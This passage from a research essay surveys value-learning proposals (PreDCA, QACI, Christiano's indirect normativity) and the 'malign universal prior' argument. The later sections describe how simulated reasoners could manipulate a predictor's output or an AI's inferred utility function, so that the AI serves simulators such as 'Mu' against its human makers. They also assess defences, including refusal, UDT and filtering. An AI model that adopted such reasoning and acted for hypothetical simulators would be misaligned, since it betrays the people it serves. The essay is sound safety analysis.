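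This is hopeless without further assumptions. Any reward function is compatible with an observed policy π, because there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Someone who drinks tea every morning may want tea, or may want coffee and get it wrong every time. An AI that doesn't know which reward function is right also can't guarantee low regret by choosing its own policy carefully. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which its regret, the difference between the best achievable result and its own, is at least half the largest regret possible.

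In ordinary learning, a preference for simplicity rescues the learner from results of this kind. Here it doesn't, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner just produces π.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
- The person hates everything they do, and always picks the action they like least.

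Applying p to R produces π for any correct pair, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each absurd pair consists of a description of π and a few extra instructions, so its length is within a small constant of the minimum. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a sensible pair is longer, because it also specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. If π takes a million bits, an absurd pair 50 more and a sensible pair 1,000 more, a prior that halves with each extra bit gives the absurd pair 2^950 times the probability of the sensible one.

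Every sensible pair of planner and reward function also has an opposite, in which the reward function has the reverse sign and the planner treats rewards as penalties. This opposite pair produces the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to describe, but an AI that adopted its reward function would work against everything the person wants.

The theorem holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which these small operations have short programs. One could design a language that encodes the correct pair as a single 0, but only by already knowing which pair is correct. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's aims or rationality that it can't deduce from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

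The theorem is a limited problem for Christiano's U, because his agent only has to predict π, which the theorem takes as known. The emulated people then use their own normative assumptions to decide which of their habits are mistakes. An AI that extracts preferences directly, without emulating people, has to get these assumptions from somewhere else.

### Does the structure of human values help?

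In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that values are easier to infer than many AI researchers suppose, because people hold most of their values for the sake of other values. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because he can infer this from other things the cousin surely values, such as health.

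He makes this precise by adding an outcome's intrinsic value to the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, gives flu a value of −100 and the absence of flu a value of 0, and believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 40 to 10 per cent. Vaccination then raises her expected value from −40 to −10, so it is worth 30 to her. An AI that knows how she feels about flu can predict that she will want the vaccine. If it sees her get vaccinated, it can infer how she feels about flu. The same method covers catastrophes that nobody has faced, where there is no behaviour to learn from.

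This is a good answer to de Font-Reaulx's main problem, which is how to extend a small sample of known values to everything else. But it doesn't rule out the mirror image. If flu has a value of +100, so that vaccination is worth −30, and Miriam always picks the option she values least, she still gets vaccinated and all the links between her values still hold. To exclude this reading, the AI has to assume that people generally act to get what they want. De Font-Reaulx assumes this, citing neuroscientific evidence that brains compute expected values. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is about behaviour, and an agent with a brain recording would also have a lot of evidence about the mechanism behind it. But the agent would still need an assumption about which signal in the recording represents what the person wants.

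Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), builds the assumption into a measure of how well a utility function explains an agent. The function has to be one that the agent is good at maximising, and it mustn't be contrived. In the version that Kosoy presented in a talk, the score is

−log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well by U) − K(U),

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a person's behaviour, with 200 for what they want, 500 for their skill at getting it and 300 for quirks. If we draw the random policies from a universal prior, the four readings come out roughly as follows.

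| Reading | Share of policies that do at least as well | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants what the 200-bit function describes | 2^(-700) | 200 | 500 |
| They want to do exactly what they do | 2^(-1000) | 1,000 | 0 |
| They want nothing | 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| They want the opposite of the 200-bit function | nearly 1 | about 200 | about −200 |

The first reading wins clearly, though simply counting the bits in each pair would not have singled it out. This result depends on simple policies being more likely to be drawn. As one reader pointed out, the second reading wins if all sequences of actions are equally likely and there are enough actions. Over a million yes-or-no decisions, only one sequence in 2^1,000,000 matches the person's exactly, and a penalty of 1,000 bits is small by comparison.

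Kosoy regards this as a reply to Mindermann and Armstrong. The measure does exclude their absurd pairs, but it relies on the assumption that people are skilled at pursuing their aims, which is the kind of normative assumption they said was necessary. Kosoy argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned already treats people as having values and making choices by them. It is not known whether the measure picks out a single utility function. Kosoy conjectured that two functions which make the same ideal policy optimal must be equivalent in a certain sense, but has since added that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

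### PreDCA: a goal that consists of finding the author

In Kosoy's design PreDCA ("Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance"), the AI's goal is to find out who brought it into existence and to help them. The definition of this goal contains no brain recording.

For each of many hypotheses about the universe, the AI uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's theory, to determine which programs the universe runs, and the measure above to determine which of those programs are agents. It then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These include the programmer who started the AI, but also the programmer's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and any distant aliens that could have invaded Earth first.

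Kosoy uses cause and effect to distinguish the user from other agents. If the AI starts up in a room with one person who reads its screen while it watches them through a camera, each quickly affects what the other sees. No other agent has such a tight feedback loop with the AI early on. The AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user or more than one. In each remaining hypothesis, it infers the user's utility function and uses it to score policies under that hypothesis. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across these hypotheses.

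The AI's goal depends on the user as they were before the AI could affect them, so the AI has no incentive to change the user's mind afterwards. This deals with one form of the worry about influence more neatly than Christiano's proposal does, because the definition itself sets the point after which the AI's influence no longer counts.

PreDCA also bears on which prior an AI should have. Kosoy considers an AI aligned with a user if it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own prior, though the AI may have seen more evidence. A universal prior is therefore right only if it is close to the user's prior. Kosoy hopes that the two differ no more than two universal priors with different reference machines do. Such a difference doesn't matter in the end if the AI can learn without fatal mistakes. In the real world some mistakes are fatal, so Kosoy expects the difference to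 matter, though perhaps not critically. One version of the design has the AI infer the user's prior along with their utility function.

Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, found a flaw in the first step. For example, one program might search for a proof that some mathematical system is inconsistent, while another succeeds only if the system is consistent. Either program's result determines the other's. Even if the universe runs only the first, it would look different had the second given a different result, so the test counts both as running. Soto concludes that the test finds the computations whose results the universe contains information about, which is a broader class than the computations it runs. An AI that uses the test to look for agents could therefore find some that aren't running.

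He also doubts that designers can write a classifier good enough to tell the user from everything that might resemble one, because the AI has to search so many hypotheses. And he worries that, because the AI extracts values from people as they are at one moment, their passing quirks could permanently affect the future along with their considered values. Christiano's emulated community would at least have time to notice its quirks.

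Kosoy has renamed the design twice, first to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation, and it remains informal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy plans to move from an informal model to a rigorous but unrealistic one, and then to relax the unrealistic assumptions step by step. Kosoy now reports a seemingly satisfactory way to drop the theory's most awkward feature, the rule that running an extra computation can never make the world worse. Kosoy's research group hopes to build a superintelligent AI on these principles, but only if the theory is far more developed, the group has checked its assumptions both in theory and on scaled-down models, and there is no time for stronger checks because other projects are about to build an unaligned AI and refuse to pause. Progress depends on very few people. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy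 asked for money to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing, according to the funding page.

### QACI: a goal that starts from a file

Tamsin Leake's QACI, which stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", keeps Christiano's idea of asking a hypothetical person but doesn't emulate a brain from a scan. A real person sits at a computer holding one file, the question, and after a fixed interval saves another, the answer. The AI's goal refers to what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sets out the mathematics, and they believe they have filled in most of the critical details.

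The definition has to locate the original file in the universe to give "what the answer would have been" a meaning. It covers programs that might generate the world, along with rules for finding a piece of data in that world and replacing it, and it gives more weight to simpler ones. Suppose the question file is a billion random bits. A rule could contain the file itself, but it would then be a billion bits long. A program for the laws of physics and a rule that points to a spot on a particular disk would together be far shorter. The reasoning is the same as in the brain-recording example, but here the designers have written it into the goal, so the AI doesn't need to ask whether to weight worlds by simplicity when it interprets that goal.

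Orthogonal, Leake's research organisation, argues that this is an easier target than it may seem. To build an AI that makes diamonds, designers would need a definition of "diamond" that survives any discovery in physics. QACI only has to identify two files and the causal link between them. The person in between can supply the rest, and if that person wanted diamonds, the AI would make diamonds. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* leaves even more to the past user. The AI makes a single decision, which may be to run itself again with different inputs, and the hypothetical user can work out which decision theory it should follow. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem doesn't block QACI or Christiano's proposal, because both need the person's answers and not a list of their preferences.

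The hard part is finding the right copy of the file. Random bits make the file's content unique, but computers copy data constantly, so the same file can exist in several places. Suppose the shortest rule that points to a backup is 10 bits shorter than the shortest rule that points to the copy the person reads. The backup then gets 1,024 times the weight. If the AI imagines a new question in the backup, the person still reads the old one and gives the old answer, so the AI learns nothing about how they would have answered the new one. Leake treats this as a separate research problem called "blob location", with its own heading in Leake's index of the project, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*. A designer can try to choose a moment before any copies exist, but the definition still has to pick out that moment, and the lengths of the rules that do so depend on the reference machine.

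## Would the assumption lead the agent to believe it is in a simulation?

An agent that traces its goal back to the people around it relies on those people being what they seem. In 2012 Christiano claimed without argument that an AI using a universal distribution would be living in a simulation, possibly one run by a hostile operator. He gave an argument in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) reviews that argument and the main objections to it.

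The malign prior argument concerns a predictor that conditions the universal prior on a stream of data, for example from a camera. Its owners use the predictions to make an important decision. The argument has four steps:

1. Some very short programs generate whole worlds in which reasoners evolve. Xu's example is the Game of Life. The universal prior ignores running time, so such a program may run for as long as it takes life to appear and spread through its universe.
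2. A program makes predictions only if it prints something, so it also needs a rule for reading data out of its world, such as "print the state of this cell every million steps". Reasoners who discover that their physics is simple can work out which reading rules are short and take control of the places those rules read.
3. Some of these reasoners want influence beyond their own universe. They simulate other civilisations, look for people who are about to decide something important with a universal prior, and put the data those people's sensors record where a reading rule will pick it up.
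4. Their program has then predicted everything correctly and kept its weight. At the crucial moment the reasoners supply a false continuation, and the predictor's owners act on it.

An obvious objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then makes false predictions must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu answers that the reasoners, who exist because of the program's physics, decide to lie, so the lie doesn't have to be written into the program and adds no bits. Not all such civilisations have to behave this way. Christiano counts a strategy that a civilisation adopts with probability 1/1,000 as adding 10 bits.

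Xu uses an invented language, python^10, to illustrate how the shortest program can be an indirect one. It works like Python, except that every letter outside quotation marks has to appear ten times. A program with 1,000 such letters would need 10,000 in python^10. But the exec command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. Writing exec takes 40 letters and the quoted program takes 1,000, for a total of 1,040. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all its shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs a camera's data might do so by simulating another universe with its own inhabitants.

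### Which description is shorter?

A program that produces the camera's data by generating our universe must also find the camera in it. Physics doesn't single out the camera, so the program must pick out one planet and one sensor, follow the sensor as it moves, and reproduce how it turns light into bits. The reasoners' program needs only their physics and a rule for reading output from their universe, because the reasoners search for the camera themselves.

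Suppose the honest program needs 300 bits to specify our universe and another 400 to find the camera, for a total of 700. The dishonest program needs 250 bits for the reasoners' universe and reading rule, 10 for the chance that they attempt this at all, and 100 because they pick one of 2^100 interesting predictors at random to imitate. Its total is 360 bits, so it has 2^340 times the weight of the honest program. If finding the camera took only 50 bits, the honest program would total 350 bits and have 1,024 times the weight of the dishonest one. All these figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates.

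The reasoners save bits by ignoring any data stream that isn't used to make an important decision. This is called the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given group of reasoners, and that one in 1,000 decisions matters to that group. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight by 10^9 to 10^12, which saves 30 to 40 bits.

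He also estimates how many bytes it takes to specify the reasoners' world. A program for the Game of Life can be as short as 6 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and a reading rule 2. He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes and compares this with the observations behind an important decision, which he puts at a megabyte or more. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because honest programs have to reproduce the same megabyte and may also do it with a short description of physics and a pointer. The result depends on the difference between the two total lengths, which could be small, and either total could be larger.

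Wei Dai worked out a cleaner comparison, which Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Predictoria is a universe where someone uses the universal prior. Adversaria has the same laws but different starting conditions, and its inhabitants have built a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria's planet, with hidden machines that can alter events. The two hypotheses have lengths

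K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start) + K(pointer to the planet)

and

K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start) + K(pointer to one replica).

A pointer to one place takes about as many bits in either universe, so each replica gets roughly the weight of the original planet, and the replicas together get a trillion times as much. Dai adds that this works only if civilisations like Predictoria's fairly often turn into civilisations like Adversaria's. The simulators can also stop a replica after interfering with it and start a new one from an undisturbed copy, so their share doesn't shrink as time passes without any interference.

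Wyeth answers that a hypothesis of this kind also has to specify when the interference happens. Fewer than 2,048 moments have descriptions of 10 bits or less, so such moments become rare over a long history. A predictor in Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that nobody will interfere. He concedes that this could take many years, and that the fear of interference might return around important decisions.

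He had previously rejected the whole argument. He thought the universal prior weighted hypotheses correctly, so if it gave simulators significant weight, people should too, and there was no attack. He also thought that Adversaria had no advantage, since its inhabitants must specify the planet as well. Conversations at a conference persuaded him that they can skip part of that specification because they simulate only decision-makers, whereas an ordinary hypothesis about our universe could place the source of the data inside a star or a cloud of dust. The universal prior does not build in the assumption that its data will reach a machine that makes predictions, so the simulation hypothesis gains weight by explaining why it does. People need no such explanation, because they know that anything that reasons about the universe is part of it.

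Wyeth compares this argument to proving God's existence with "I think, therefore God exists." He still sees many obstacles, since Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligence fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain people who care about influencing other mathematical universes. He suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake, and he guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

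### Can the reasoners steer what their program prints?

A critic of Christiano's post objects that people inside a program can't see what it prints. Christiano answered at length in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The critic considers a small Turing machine with 80 instructions for its output, each of which may be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". The machine's inhabitants can't infer these instructions from the physics they observe, so they face 3^80 possibilities, about 10^38, all equally likely. Being more intelligent doesn't help them guess. The critic therefore thinks that building a conspicuous beacon is no more likely to affect the output than anything else they might do.

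Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't have to know the rule. Rules that read one particular camera are also a tiny fraction of all possible rules, so he compares that fraction with the fraction of rules an advanced civilisation can influence. It could control the highest-energy events in its universe, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, and build a quadrillion cameras, all at once. If one rule in 10^40 reads the original camera and one in 10^30 reads the highest-energy events, the civilisation has a 10^10-fold advantage. He grants that the camera has some advantages, since it comes earlier in history and has less going on around it, but he considers them small.

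I think this reply convincingly answers the claim that deliberate influence is impossible. But it doesn't show that the controllable fraction is larger, because Christiano has no way to measure either one.

The critic also doubts that the inhabitants would have a motive to manipulate the output. If they believe that someone will stop running their world once it outputs a false prediction, most of them will not want to make one deliberately. Christiano, however, expects them to risk very little. For example, they could make the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise go about their own affairs, which would reduce the strategy's weight in the prior by about 7 bits.

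In 2024, nostalgebraist raised a different doubt. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so reasoners inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. They can only study people who use a computable substitute. Anyone who needs answers in a reasonable time will choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that has to simulate galaxies before it prints anything is extremely slow. The reasoners can therefore influence the universal prior, but they can't predict how it will be used. They can predict how people will use the substitute, but it gives their program hardly any weight.

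Self-reference is also a problem if the reasoners simulate a predictor that in turn runs their own world. Each layer includes stars and planets that have nothing to do with the prediction, so the innermost copy of their world runs far behind the original. The reasoners therefore see which of their actions the predictor read only long after they have taken it.

One person replied that a full simulation was unnecessary. An expert on a government panel can guess what will impress the government, and exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist accepted that approximate knowledge might be enough, but objected to theorists assuming that it is. Ignoring a very thin layer of air around a wing gives badly wrong answers about the forces on the whole wing, and a small error in predicting a self-referential system may likewise change the outcome completely.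 The argument depends on reasoners who understand the prior well enough to steer it, but have far less computing power than running it takes. Nobody has shown that such reasoners are possible, though the example of the experts suggests that the idea isn't absurd.

Different groups of reasoners might also cancel each other out. Xu doubts this, because weight falls so quickly with program length that one simple universe could dominate. Even a hundred equally matched groups could each act with a probability of 1 per cent and receive a hundredth of the gains on average.

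### Does the worry depend on the universal prior?

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) holds that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument can replace it. A commenter on Christiano's 2016 post had already taken a similar view, with an argument that doesn't mention programs or their lengths. The commenter argued that any realistic AI is smaller than its surroundings and has to reason about them abstractly. If it has good grounds to think that an alien superintelligence has strong reasons to simulate it, it should think it is probably in one of that superintelligence's simulations.

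According to a reviewer of Xu's post, the attack requires an agent that prefers simple explanations, is intelligent enough to work out what other civilisations would do, and considers hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. The reviewer imagines a being that wizards summon to save their world. It can understand the world's laws without positing simulators. But it wonders why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or a drop of seawater, and the best explanation it finds is that many civilisations would choose to simulate the summoned being's point of view. It concludes that the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to please them.

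This makes the problem harder to avoid by choosing another prior. The speed prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run, might reduce the weight of simulated civilisations because they take long to evolve. But *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a hypothesis can be fast and compact if it reasons about how likely aliens are to interfere instead of simulating them. Xu reports that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the preferences built into neural networks. Abram Demski's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026, also includes a discussion of whether the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive.

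If Matolcsi is right, a weaker inductive prior improves an agent's safety less than Christiano's 2012 comment suggests. A prior too narrow to represent simulators would keep the agent from believing it is in a simulation. But an AI that must understand its makers well enough to predict their considered judgments can probably also understand why someone might simulate it.

With Solomonoff induction, the prior may give simulators more weight than they deserve. In the general version of the argument, however, the agent may be right that most copies of it are in simulations, and the difficulty is deciding what to do about it.

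### An updateless agent can act for its unsimulated copies

UDT doesn't give a world program more weight for printing the right data, so simulators can't influence a UDT agent by predicting data better than other programs do. They can still run the agent's code, and its policy then prescribes the same response to a given input inside their simulations as outside them.

Suppose that simulated copies outweigh unsimulated ones by 1,000 to 1, but that an unsimulated copy controls a billion times as much of what the agent values. Suppose also that a simulated copy can gain 1 unit of value by doing what the simulators want.

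| Policy | Simulated copies | Unsimulated copy | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the simulators want | 1,000 × 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Act as if unsimulated | 0 | 1 × 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The agent does better by a factor of a million if it acts as though it is not in a simulation. It can be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it is in one and still have no reason to act as though it is.

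The 2016 commenter noticed that this doesn't require full UDT. An updating agent that thinks it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being unsimulated compares the same quantities and reaches the same decision, if it cares about the outcome and not just about being right. A pure predictor isn't protected in this way, because its score depends only on how often its predictions come true, and most of its copies are in simulations.

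The factor of a billion comes from the agent's values, so it doesn't apply to every agent. An agent that wants only a high number on its own reward channel can get one as easily inside a simulation as outside, and the simulators then win by 1,000 to 1. The simulators could also offer more, since they own a universe. If they give each simulated copy more than a million units of something it values, obeying them becomes the better policy. This is the same difficulty as Demski's Lizard World in Section 4. Christiano's 2012 goal offers some protection, since an AI that cares only about U has no use for extra galaxies unless the emulated community would count them toward U.

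*Some problems with making induction benign* considers building the same idea into the predictor by giving more weight to copies that have more influence. It describes aliens who, instead of using computers, build real planets, or "zoos", where history unfolds as it did on Earth until hidden machines interfere. A zoo is real, but a single zoo affects less of the universe than an original Earth does. However, designers have to define influence in advance. If they measure it by, say, the volume of space within reach, the aliens can increase each zoo's weight by putting it next to an enormous, worthless void. A reader replied that no separate measure is necessary, because an agent with the correct utility function will already care more about the copies that matter.

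### Refusing to cooperate removes the motive

The agent's policy also affects whether the simulations exist. Suppose a simulation uses 1 unit of its operators' resources and successfully steering the agent gains them 50 units. They will run it only if they think the chance of success is above 2 per cent. If they can predict the agent's policy, they will not simulate an agent that ignores them whatever it sees, but they will have reason to simulate one that always gives in.

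One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post concluded that the malign prior may be more a problem of decision theory than of belief. They argued that the agent should refuse to do what the simulators want, because simulators will try to invade its prior only if it would respond. The participant treated the probability that a simulator is at work as depending on a "logical counterfactual", a supposition about what the agent's own algorithm does. That probability falls to zero under the supposition that the algorithm ignores simulators.

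Another participant objected that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory. The agent can't tell which hypotheses are malign. It only finds that its model of the world starts to predict that most of the available actions will be disastrous. It can't decide to ignore its beliefs because they are adversarial, since that judgment is also a belief. The participants never agreed on what the counterfactual meant, and the one who had proposed it admitted that nobody has formalised it.

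UDT has a partial answer to the objection, because a world program's weight depends on its length, which no simulator can change. But if designers build the "mathematical intuition" in Dai's UDT from a predictor with a universal prior, simulators can try to corrupt its estimates of what the world programs do. If they succeed, the agent will compare its policies using false estimates.

Refusal also deters only simulators who want to influence this agent and can foresee its refusal, not those who simulate history out of curiosity. Xu describes a version for whole civilisations, in which everyone distrusts the universal prior, so nobody uses it for important decisions and nobody gains by manipulating it. He notes that this fails if some civilisation hasn't noticed the danger, or has so much computing power that it starts using a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thinks of the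 idea.

### Simulators can attack the search for the agent's values

The calculation with 1,000 and a billion assumes that the agent knows what it values. The 2016 commenter who raised the worry about Mu accepted the calculation for such an agent, but objected that a real AI would first have to discover its utility function. Mu can attack that process. Suppose the AI learns its goal by inferring what a human wants from the human's behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In Mu's simulations, the AI watches a "muman", which behaves like a human during the learning period but has Mu's values. If nearly all copies of the AI are watching mumans, the AI may conclude that its utility function is probably Mu's.

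How much damage this does depends on how the AI handles its uncertainty, as in Demski's example of rainbows and puppies. The weights and stakes are the same as before, but the probabilities are now about 0.001 for being unsimulated and 0.999 for being simulated. One design applies each teacher's values only to that teacher's world, while another treats the AI's utility function as a single unknown fact that applies everywhere.

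| How the teacher's values apply | Expected value of serving the human | Expected value of serving Mu |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the teacher's own world | about 1,000,000 | about 1 |
| In all worlds | about 1,000 | about 999,000 |

In the top row, the AI favours serving the human by a factor of a million, as before. In the bottom row, it favours serving Mu by a factor of about 1,000, because it is 99.9 per cent sure that Mu's values are its own and the unsimulated world is the best place to promote them. In this row, the large stakes that previously protected the human are now a reason to serve Mu.

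Even if designers choose the arrangement in the top row, the AI must still correctly identify the worlds, the teacher in each, and what that teacher wants, and a bad prior can mislead it at each step. A participant who replied to the commenter agreed that UDT fixes some possible problems, but thought that "something like the universal prior" still plays a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function.

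The proposals in Section 6 are examples of this. QACI, PreDCA and the version of Christiano's proposal that searches for the most likely source of a record of human output all rely on program length. Xu discusses a plan of this type under the heading "Hail mary", as something a desperate humanity might try. Few decisions made with a universal prior could matter more than choosing a definition that will control the entire future, so reasoners inside the prior have a strong reason to compete to influence it. Xu expects the resulting utility function to represent some simulated universe, though it might still include a fraction of human values if the reasoners bargain with other civilisations.

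UDT can't fix this, however well it handles its beliefs. If the program that best fits the record contains strangers who imitate a human until the record ends, then U is by definition whatever they output after that. The AI hasn't been deceived about U, and it has no reason to prefer the number a real human would have produced. The inference in Section 6, that a search for the shortest explanation of the data would find something like a human brain, therefore holds only if the explanation with a real human is shorter than the one with the strangers. Nobody can make that comparison with confidence.

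### Could designers filter out simulation hypotheses?

A later participant in the 2016 discussion didn't see why Mu was a threat, because Mu can tamper only with AIs it is simulating. If every copy of the AI acts as if it is unsimulated, the simulated copies will recover corrupted utility functions, but the unsimulated one will be watching a real human and will recover the correct utility function. In this participant's view, Mu can't influence an AI that doesn't think about Mu.

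The answer was that filtering out simulation hypotheses is hard because it isn't clear how to specify what to filter. The participant immediately agreed and said they had overlooked the need for a formal definition.

It is hard to define which worlds the AI should ignore. A rule against worlds in which the AI runs inside a computer simulation would not exclude zoos, which are made of ordinary matter. A rule against worlds with powerful aliens would miss hypotheses that never represent the aliens and only assign a probability to their interference. A broad rule excludes too much. An AI that ignores every world in which something simulates it would also ignore Omega in the counterfactual mugging, who may make its prediction by running the agent. In Christiano's scheme, the emulated researchers control the AI by simulating it, so the same rule would make the AI disregard the connection that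 gives it a reason to do what they want.

Other defences try to make the honest hypothesis competitive without ruling out its rivals. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using almost no bits. "Find the place in the universe where this code is running" would then be a short description, and the honest program would no longer need hundreds of bits to locate the camera. With the earlier figures, reducing the number of bits from 400 to 50 is enough to put the honest program ahead. This change doesn't distinguish an original Earth from a zoo, because the same code runs in both.

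For that case the commenter proposed a cautious way of learning values. Honest and malign hypotheses make mostly the same predictions about the teacher until the later moments when the simulators plan to interfere. This is because a malign hypothesis loses weight if it gets an observed action wrong. The agent could give little importance to times when the predictions differ, and learn the teacher's intermediate goals, such as keeping options open or gathering resources. The commenter thought it plausible that this would produce acceptable behaviour. Since the agent would learn only intermediate goals, someone else would still have to settle the final ones.

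A simpler safeguard is to have the agent stop and ask whenever its hypotheses conflict. The reviewer of Xu's post doubted that designers could set the threshold for stopping. An agent that stops at every small conflict will never do anything. If it ignores hypotheses below some probability, it may discard the honest one, because it may assign the malign hypotheses astronomically higher probability.

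Xu considers withholding information from the simulators instead. Designers could base their choice of reference machine on some very precise detail of history, so that nobody could know which version of the prior they would use without simulating that history exactly. Simulators could then no longer concentrate on decisions where the prior happens to favour their universe, and they would lose an advantage that Xu put at a factor of a million to a billion. Simulators with enough computing power might still manage to simulate the history, and those in different universes might work together to cover every likely choice of machine.
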